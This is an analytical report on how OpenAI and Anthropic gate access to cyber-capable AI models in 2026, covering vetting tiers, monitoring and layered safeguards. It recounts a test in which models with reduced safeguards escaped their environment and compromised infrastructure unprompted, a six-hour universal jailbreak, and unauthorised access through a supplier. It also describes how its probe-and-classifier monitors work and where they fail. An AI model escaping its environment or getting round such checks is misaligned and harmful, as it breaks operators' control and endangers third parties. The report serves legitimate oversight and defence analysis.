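The institute believes developers usually judged a cyber skill by the harm it could do and rarely asked which defenders needed it. Denying a skill to everyone holds back honest security teams, but a capable attacker can use an open-weight model or steal a closed one, and a state might build its own. Defenders would then face attacks that use skills the developers had denied them.

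IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, a later memo on the role of government, summarises three approaches. Developers would promote access to low-risk skills, encouraging as many defenders as possible to adopt them. They would manage access to medium-risk skills, giving them to selected groups under controls. They would deny access by default to skills on the level of a state's hackers, with exceptions for a few defenders. In one strict version, the operator would keep the model in-house and use it to test other organisations' defences on their behalf.

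To choose an approach, a developer measures the model's skill, sets a goal such as fixing widely used open-source software, and rates the possible users. The rating depends on how securely a user could handle the model and how much other people rely on that user's work. A large cloud provider would score well on both and a small business probably on neither, so the proposal makes access somewhat unequal by design.

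Differential access combines two kinds of help. The first, defensive acceleration, helps defenders make better use of AI through funding, training and early access. If some of this help reaches the wrong person, it does little harm, provided the skills are widely available anyway. The second, conditional extension of capability, gives approved users something the developer refuses to everyone else. A mistaken approval matters much more in this case, because it gives an attacker a tool the developer would otherwise have refused them.

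IAPS recommends that the US government support both by evaluating models' cyber skills with standard tests, funding research into defensive tools, and writing technical guidance on access controls. It also recommends that government reward developers for serving important defenders, such as infrastructure operators and security companies, and help local authorities adopt AI through grants and training. None of these recommendations would have officials approve individual users, so the developer would still decide whom to trust.

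### The first stages of Trusted Access for Cyber

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that could work on a task for hours or days. OpenAI restricted ordinary users' access to cyber capabilities through refusal training and classifiers that monitored for suspicious activity. People who passed an automated identity check faced fewer restrictions, and security teams that needed a more capable or permissive model could request access to an invitation-only level. The programme still prohibited all participants from stealing data, making or spreading malware, and testing systems without permission. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing open-source software and critical infrastructure.

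By mid-April OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks. The model could also analyse compiled software without the source code. Defenders need this capability to examine suspected malware, but attackers can use it to look for vulnerabilities in commercial products. OpenAI offered the model only to the programme's highest tiers, starting with vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

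OpenAI warned that it might limit access for customers with zero data retention, which means it does not store their requests, and for customers who reached its models through another company's platform. Both arrangements leave OpenAI with fewer logs, but security firms may want one of them because their requests can reveal their clients' weaknesses.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) sets out three levels of access and illustrates them with sample conversations. In one, a user asks for a working exploit for a published vulnerability to check that a fix is effective. For an ordinary user, the system flags the request or offers safer help, such as a program that checks for outdated versions. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a practice server to try it on. When the user then asks to test the exploit on a live website,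 the trusted-access version declines, but GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, the most permissive level, prepares the attack and tries it on the practice server.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber first to defenders of critical infrastructure, with stronger identity checks and monitoring for misuse. The preview was meant to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, but not to be much more capable. The full version, released in June, was also more capable. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that it turned 39.5% of the known vulnerabilities in a test called ExploitGym into working exploits, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5.

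By then OpenAI had also launched Daybreak, a wider set of security products and partnerships. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* presents it as a more open alternative to Anthropic's tightly restricted Mythos model. In June, OpenAI described Trusted Access for Cyber as the "governance model" for Daybreak, meaning the rules on who may use it and how. The company has since used the names Daybreak and Trusted Access for Cyber almost interchangeably.

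### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users its general models with fewer safeguards, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for cybersecurity, for people who develop exploits or test defences by attacking them. The first new model in Red was GPT-5.6-Cyber.

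OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed high-risk requests, such as combining several exploits or getting around login checks, in each access tier. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users in the Blue tier. In the Red tier, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Blue removes the filters that OpenAI runs around the model, so the small difference between the first two figures suggests that refusal training was blocking nearly all of these requests. However, OpenAI chose high-risk requests for the test, and Blue may make a bigger difference to everyday defensive work.

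One of the examples published in August is a request for a program that bypasses the Mac's protection for stored passwords and reads the browser's login data. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber accepted the request. A security tester might use such a program to show a client how much an intruder could steal, but criminals sell malware that does the same thing. In May, OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities its safeguards still blocked for approved users. Whether the August example counts as theft depends on who runs the program and on whose computer.

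The specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into exploits, but did worse on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports. A company without Red access could therefore still do much of the same defensive work.

### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released its next special model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) relays test results in which the model wrote working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in Linux, which runs much of the internet, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same tooling. The model also found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. OpenAI rated the model's cyber skill as Critical on its own risk scale, one level above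 GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Access is correspondingly narrower. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI began with a small number of approved customers because of concern that the model could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands. Each organisation in Daybreak Red needs separate approval for this model. OpenAI's help page gave the following rules at the end of November.

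| Model | Users without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except in organisations that also have Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
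| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access with separate approval |

As OpenAI's general models have improved, it has excluded the newest ones from Blue. This affects independent researchers most, because OpenAI accepts applications for Red only from organisations. They can still use GPT-6.2 Astra, but with the same safeguards as any other customer. The restrictions therefore limit them more with each generation, even though they have passed the identity check.

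### How an attacker might get in

An individual applicant must be an adult with a paid plan, verify their identity, and register at least one physical security key, a small device that confirms a login and cannot be copied by a fake website. OpenAI then decides whether to approve them, considering their intended use and their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Organisations describe their security work and name the workspace they want to use. After approval, the safeguards stay at their normal level until someone switches Daybreak on.

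An identity check can establish who a person is but not what they intend to do. An attacker might also apply with someone else's documents, or recruit a person with a clean record. However, an attacker who deceived OpenAI as an individual applicant would gain fairly little, because they would get access only to Daybreak Blue. In the August test, Blue barely increased the share of high-risk requests that GPT-5.6 Sol completed. It could still help an attacker somewhat, since users at the equivalent level in May could get an exploit written for a known vulnerability.

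An approved organisation's account would be worth more to an attacker. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counted 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September, with thousands of users in total, and an attacker needs to compromise only one. Physical keys make it much harder to steal a person's login, but they do not protect the text keys that programs use to query a model, such as the stolen keys used in the hacktivist's campaign. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts programs' requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered. That should stop a thief who has only the key, but not an intruder who sends requests from a compromised computer inside the organisation.

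Insiders are harder still to exclude, because they have a real identity, a valid login and an approved address. An employer can limit Daybreak to particular staff, and OpenAI requires legal declarations and monitors use. Yet monitoring probably works less well on these accounts than on ordinary ones, because much of their approved work looks like an intrusion and OpenAI usually cannot see whether the system's owner has permitted it. In the May example, the conversation contains no proof that the user controlled the live website.

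OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay "within the scope that researchers set". This training guards against the model straying onto other systems by itself, but a dishonest user can still set a false scope.

Models with reduced safeguards can act in ways that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, describes an incident that happened while the company was testing its own models' cyber skills with reduced safeguards. The models got out of the test environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Checking customers' identities doesn't reduce this risk, and every customer with reduced safeguards takes on some of it. OpenAI advises these customers to isolate the models from the open internet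 and to have an automatic reviewer check risky actions before the model carries them out.

OpenAI's main announcements from February to September 2026 do not include the number of applicants it rejected or the number of approved users it later caught misusing their access. Outsiders can therefore judge the design of the checks but not how often they fail, though OpenAI expects some misuse to get through.

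### The defender's window

An attacker who cannot pass the checks can wait for an open-weight model to catch up. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman acknowledges in *The Defender's Window* that such models are only a few months behind. The case for the programme therefore depends on how defenders use that time.

In August 2026 more than 100 companies and organisations signed an open letter about this period, which they called the defenders' window. Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among them, along with banks, card companies and security firms. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* gives the full text. The signatories argue that software and networks contain weaknesses built up over many years, and that AI now makes these much easier to find and fix. They argue that if defenders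 act first, attackers will have fewer weaknesses to exploit when their models catch up. Many of the signatories sell AI or security products and would profit from the surge in spending they call for, but their argument doesn't depend on their motives.

The programme's benefit depends on how quickly people can repair what the models find. In June, OpenAI wrote that the bottleneck had moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them. Its tool Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and automatic checks had counted more than 500,000 others as fixed. These figures do not measure how many users have installed the fixes.

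Many important programs also have very few people to repair them. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open-source projects, which found that in 94% of them, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year. Large numbers of AI-written reports, many of them wrong, can leave such a team worse off. OpenAI therefore started Patch the Planet with the security company Trail of Bits, paying experts to check the findings and proposed fixes before they reach the developers. The first five-day effort found hundreds of issues to review, and the projects accepted dozens of patches, with more on the way. Even with expert help, finding problems was faster than fixing them.

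Defenders can do some of their work with publicly available models. Brockman asked one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, to inspect his personal website, and in about 15 minutes it found 13 weaknesses, though many were probably harmless on their own. It then spent about an hour fixing them. A small organisation with outdated software and badly chosen settings might gain more from using a public model now than from applying for a restricted one. The restricted models matter more to people who look for unknown vulnerabilities in browsers and operating systems, whose work benefits everyone who uses those products.

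### Small organisations and other countries

Leaders of charities and other nonprofits have objected that the window may close before they can use it. The International Civil Society Centre's *An Open Letter from Civil Society Leaders* estimates that it will last six to twelve months and warns of a "civilisational failure" if defensive AI protects the largest companies but not the organisations that help the most vulnerable people. The signatories mainly want money, trained staff and shared defences. Vetting is a further obstacle, because an organisation without a security team will struggle to describe its security work convincingly in an application.

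OpenAI has said from early on that it wants to avoid this outcome. In April, it promised "clear, objective criteria" and argued that nobody should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Its action plan from the same month rejects both unrestricted release and confining advanced cyber skills to "a small number of selected organizations". But OpenAI now also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. This is a sensible way to get the most protection from a limited number of approvals, and it is close to what IAPS recommended. It also favours a security firm with thousands of clients over a charity that protects only itself, and it leaves OpenAI considerable discretion.

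The October proposals respond to the objection mostly with calls for investment. OpenAI blames long-standing problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance, and calls on governments to help modernise defences while advanced AI reaches more defenders. The signatories of the August letter were more specific. They asked governments to expand trusted-access programmes faster and to give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities capable AI, authorised testing and practical help. They asked AI companies for funding and training as well as access. These measures would address the shortage of money and skills, but the letter does not propose an independent body to hear appeals from rejected applicants.

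In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, which it hoped defenders would use within six months. It planned to prioritise water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source developers. Much of the sum appears to be for the use of OpenAI's own products, so the programme may cost the company well under $1 billion. The help could still be considerable for a water utility with no security budget, especially as it includes training.

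Small organisations can also benefit without passing the checks themselves. Security companies in OpenAI's partner programme use the models on behalf of their clients, who get no direct access from OpenAI. This is an efficient way to reach a school or small hospital that could not run such a model safely. But as TechInformed points out, it moves some of the responsibility for oversight onto the partners. A partner with access to many clients' networks is also an attractive target, and an intruder might gain both the model and a list of networks to attack with it.

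The help has reached some countries much sooner than others. The $1 billion programme began in the United States and is due to extend to "partner countries" later. In June, OpenAI announced trusted-access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions, and described a growing partnership with Britain. The list includes no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Organisations there may apply in the ordinary way, but they use much of the same software as everyone else and will face the same attackers when open-weight models catch up.

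## Claude Mythos: a model withheld from the public

OpenAI releases most of its models to the public with safeguards, which it relaxes for people it has vetted. In April 2026, Anthropic was stricter with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations, most of which build or maintain important software.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the scheme for sharing the model. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill at programming and reasoning. In the weeks before the announcement, the company had used it to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.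 It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to that machine. Another was in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem.

The developers of those two programs had fixed the flaws before Anthropic described them. For many vulnerabilities that still had no fix, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the details. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute it and confirm that the company had them in April.

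Anthropic withheld the model from general release because it had no safeguards that could reliably detect and block the most dangerous answers. It planned to develop such safeguards on a less capable model first, and it hoped eventually to offer models of this class to everyone. It also expected other developers to reach the same level soon, so it was withholding the model to gain time for defenders.

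### The terms of Project Glasswing

Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to look for vulnerabilities in their own systems and in open-source code, examine compiled programs, and test their defences by attacking them.

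Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The company also gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source security. Partners were to share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

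Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the project in June. Many supplied power, water, healthcare or communications, and each had to meet security requirements before it got access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access.

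Choosing partners by how many people depend on them fits the IAPS proposal, but it also gives a private company influence over its customers' competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the first day, while their smaller rivals did not. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such projects. By June, it thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, far more than it could select one by one.

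### How long the skill stayed rare

Anthropic had an interest in describing its model as exceptionally powerful, so the tests by AISI matter. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step range "The Last Ones". It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, six more than Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system, though it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial part.

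AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the model solved 71.4% of the expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The gap was within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview. As the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that day, the important difference was that anyone could already use GPT-5.5.

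The Decoder concluded that Anthropic could perhaps have skipped the extra caution, and mentioned critics who suspected that the company lacked the computing power to serve the model widely. Outsiders cannot easily test this suspicion. Anthropic might have withheld the model both for safety and for lack of computing power, and a shortage of computing power would not make the safety argument wrong.

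The results show that Anthropic could not keep this level of skill rare for long, because it had no control over OpenAI's timetable. AISI thought the skill was a by-product of general progress in programming, reasoning and working independently. If so, any developer pursuing that progress would tend to produce a model that could hack, whether or not it wanted one.

Withholding the model may still have had some benefit. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was longer than 23 days. GPT-5.5 also came with safeguards, whereas Anthropic believed it had no adequate ones for Mythos Preview. An early public release would therefore have given attackers a more dangerous product than GPT-5.5.

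The amount of added danger depends on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them to try. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The need for six hours of expert work would stop many novices but hardly delay a state's hackers. For a skilled attacker, the difference between a withheld model and a public one with safeguards may have been large on 7 April but fairly small by the end of the month.

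The tests also did not measure some of what made Mythos Preview worrying. Finding a flaw that experts have missed for 27 years is a different task from following the planted route in "The Last Ones", so two models with equal scores on the range could differ widely in their ability to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the strongest model on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic tests of turning vulnerabilities into exploits, though Anthropic had supported the development of both. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and complained that journalists had repeated it uncritically.

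Mythos Preview improved after the first comparison. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, describes tests in which a newer version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 had by then completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, this difference could easily be chance, but the success on "Cooling Tower" suggests that Anthropic still had some lead.

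In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. The open-weight Kimi K3 later matched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

### What defenders found and fixed

Anthropic reported on 22 May that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Its team considered the model's false-alarm rate lower than that of human testers.

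Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks issued a release with over five times as many patches as usual. Both companies own their code, employ people to repair it and can send updates directly to users.

By October the totals were much larger. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, says that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of the total had so far received one of the two highest severity ratings. The partners' number comes from a survey of some of them, and Anthropic thought the true impact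 was at least five times higher. These figures count vulnerabilities found, and the affected software is no safer until they are repaired. It may be less safe if the list leaks.

By late May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Experts, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that about 91% were real vulnerabilities, but only 62% were serious.

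Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious bugs to maintainers, the people who look after these projects, and they had patched 75. Anthropic said the number was low because most reports were recent, some projects repair bugs without announcing it, and the maintainers, many of them volunteers, were already overloaded. Several asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed ones.

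Fixes were still slow about five months after the launch, when the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list. Of 26,153 findings, it counted 202 as fixed and 2,096 as reported to maintainers but not confirmed as fixed. VulnCheck's fix rate of 0.8% is too low, because the total includes many findings that nobody had yet verified. But fewer than one in ten of the vulnerabilities reported to maintainers had a confirmed fix. Schneier had made a similar complaint in response to the May update, adding that Anthropic published too little detail for outsiders to understand why so few had been fixed.

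People who discover a vulnerability customarily keep it private for up to 90 days while the developer prepares a fix. That is about four times the 23 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and AISI's report on GPT-5.5. Large companies with their own repair teams could do a lot in the time they gained, but the volunteers who write code that many of those companies use could not.

A public model could do part of the work. Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes, ran on Claude Opus 4.7 when it came out in the spring. Customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, far more than the open-source projects had patched, mainly because the customers were repairing their own code. The speed of repair seems to depend more on who owns the code than on which model finds the flaw.

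In *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (8 October 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It started sending engineers to help operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks, and offered open-source projects free regular scans. More scans will help maintainers only if someone also checks the results and writes the fixes. In August, Anthropic had announced $35 million in credits, which could pay for Claude to do some of this work but not for maintainers' time.

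### A leak through a supplier

Restricting a model to selected organisations works only if nobody else gains access, and Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group had already done so. According to The Next Web, the group first used Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Its members share an interest in unreleased AI models. Fortune (2026), also citing Bloomberg, adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had used the model continuously, but not for cyberattacks.

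Anthropic did not confirm the whole account. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model* quotes a 22 April statement in which the company said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had found no evidence that its own systems were affected.

If Bloomberg's account is right, curious outsiders got around the restriction within a day. They would have had access to the model but not a copy of its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off once it knew about them. But they reportedly used the model for two weeks before a journalist, rather than Anthropic's monitoring, made this public. A foreign intelligence service would have had a stronger motive to look for the same way in, and no reason to tell a reporter about it.

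### Selling the results without the model

In August, Anthropic found a way to reach more defenders without giving them the model itself. By then, Mythos 5 had succeeded Mythos Preview. It was the less restricted counterpart of the public Fable 5, and a US order had suspended access to both for part of June. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that most of the danger arises when a user can direct a model freely. A customer who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert cannot ask the model for an exploit.

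Claude Security began running its scans on Mythos 5 for business customers. The customer chooses code to scan and gets back a list of vulnerabilities, each with a severity rating and a proposed fix, and a person has to approve every fix. Anthropic also started working with security companies to build the model into their products.

This approach takes away much of what an attacker would want, including the ability to test and improve an exploit. But an intruder who had stolen a company's source code would still find a list of its vulnerabilities very useful, so the provider needs some idea of whose code a customer is scanning. The approach also does little for security testers, who need to show that an attack works.

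### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Since the spring, Anthropic had also been running a Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security professionals its Opus and Sonnet models with fewer safeguards. It merged this programme with Glasswing on 6 October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most cyber work, including much that is legitimate. Members of the merged programme face fewer blocks, and every tier includes the latest Mythos models. The rules below come from the programme's help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood in early December.

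| Tier | Who can apply | Main work it unblocks | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks to test defences, writing exploits and attack tools | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | 25 | None |

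An independent researcher can therefore apply with a passport, a selfie and a description of their work, and get access to a Mythos model within days. Six months earlier, Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations. OpenAI keeps its newest models under standard safeguards for individuals, whereas Anthropic relies more on the safeguards that remain in each tier. Anthropic warns members that these safeguards will sometimes block permitted work.

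Red Team applicants must show that attacking systems is their job. A testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and evidence of recent work for a client. A company's in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, though Anthropic has to take the company's word for this.

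The top tier is for a small number of teams that test systems such as power grids, aircraft software and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members moved into the tier without a new review for current models, but a new applicant does not qualify just by running a power grid. A European grid operator that needs this tier therefore depends on the judgement of American officials as well as an American company.

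Members accept monitoring in return. Anthropic normally keeps their requests and the model's answers, and its staff can review those that automatic checks flag as possible misuse. Organisations already exempt from data retention for its strongest models can stay exempt for their own internal work. Anthropic plans to let other eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, which should ease defenders' worry about exposing their own weaknesses.

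Members must also use two-factor authentication and replace the keys their programs use at least every seven days. From 15 December, even the lowest tier must stop using these long-lived keys. Red Team members need company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections and background checks on staff. These rules address the stolen keys and borrowed accounts that attackers used in earlier cases. They do less to stop dishonest insiders, though the user limits give Anthropic fewer people to watch.

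Anthropic still forbids some activity in all tiers, including extortion, the mass destruction of data, and attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic. Organisations need separate approval to serve clients, and clients may not prompt the model themselves. An October version of the rules, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, also lists reasons for rejecting an organisation, including the risk that a government could force it to hand over access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the rules mention no outside body that could hear an appeal.

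### Withholding a discovery

Anthropic and OpenAI faced a related choice about what their models had discovered. On 5 December 2026, their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers.

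Both companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also strengthening safeguards on their models, including those they use internally, so the models do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

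The case for secrecy is stronger here than for an ordinary software flaw. A developer can repair a faulty program with one patch, but the same cryptographic methods are built into many products, and replacing them takes years. Publishing the weaknesses now would give attackers a long time to exploit them. However, because the statement names no algorithms, organisations cannot tell which of their systems are most exposed, and independent cryptographers cannot check how serious the weaknesses are. In April, Anthropic published hashes of the flaws it was keeping secret, but the December statement includes nothing similar.

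The companies do not expect secrecy to last. They point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Their own experience supports this, since the two rivals found such weaknesses separately within months of each other. The announcement itself may help others a little, because they now know there is something to find. Both companies had planned to take several years to move their systems to the post-quantum standards, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems done sooner.

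## Fable 5: one model sold with and without cyber safeguards

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, it hoped to offer models of that class to everyone once it had adequate safeguards. On 9 June it released the successor under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, which blocks most cyber work, and members of Project Glasswing got Claude Mythos 5, which allows it. Both cost 60% less per token than Mythos Preview.

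Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks, explains that they share the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is slightly misleading, because Fable 5 still has those capabilities. Someone who got past every safeguard on Fable 5 would be using something very close to Mythos 5.

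One test in the system card illustrates the kind of capability the safeguards restrict. Models had to write exploits for known flaws in part of the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, previously Anthropic's most capable public model.

### The layers of protection

Anthropic combines several imperfect safeguards, an approach known as defence in depth. The first is refusal training. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, and therefore the same refusal training, so the difference between them comes from the systems Anthropic runs around the model.

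The most important of these is a two-stage check. A small detector, called a probe, monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a classifier. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. This presumably saves money, since the classifier reads only a fraction of the traffic. The check follows an earlier design in which Anthropic replaced separate classifiers for requests and answers with a single one that reads both, because an answer can look harmless when read without the request.

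Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful exchanges about hacking, imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most, and further examples generated by automated attackers. It concentrated on long agentic tasks, which it considered the main route to widespread abuse. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to write exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, after an average of 27 turns. Fable 5 could therefore do some work before the safeguards intervened, though the early turns may consist largely of reading code.

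When the system blocks a request, it usually sends it to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes this as a far better experience than a refusal. A programmer whose harmless question triggers the classifier still gets an answer from a strong model. A malicious user may get one too, because the safeguards on Opus 4.8 are weaker. In Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of a set of short offensive tasks, compared with 5% for Fable 5. Rerouting therefore keeps attackers from using Fable 5's additional skill but doesn't reduce the help they could already get from Opus 4.8.

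Anthropic also keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from customers who reach the models through another company's platform. It promised not to train new models on these records, to log every time a person looks at them, and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases. The records can help Anthropic detect attacks spread over many requests and find jailbreaks that the classifier missed. This analysis usually comes too late to prevent the first use of a jailbreak, but it can shorten how long the jailbreak works.

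Several layers protect better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose, hypothetically, that two layers each miss 10% of malicious requests. If the failures are unrelated, 1% of malicious requests get past both. If every disguise that works on one layer also works on the other, 10% still get through.

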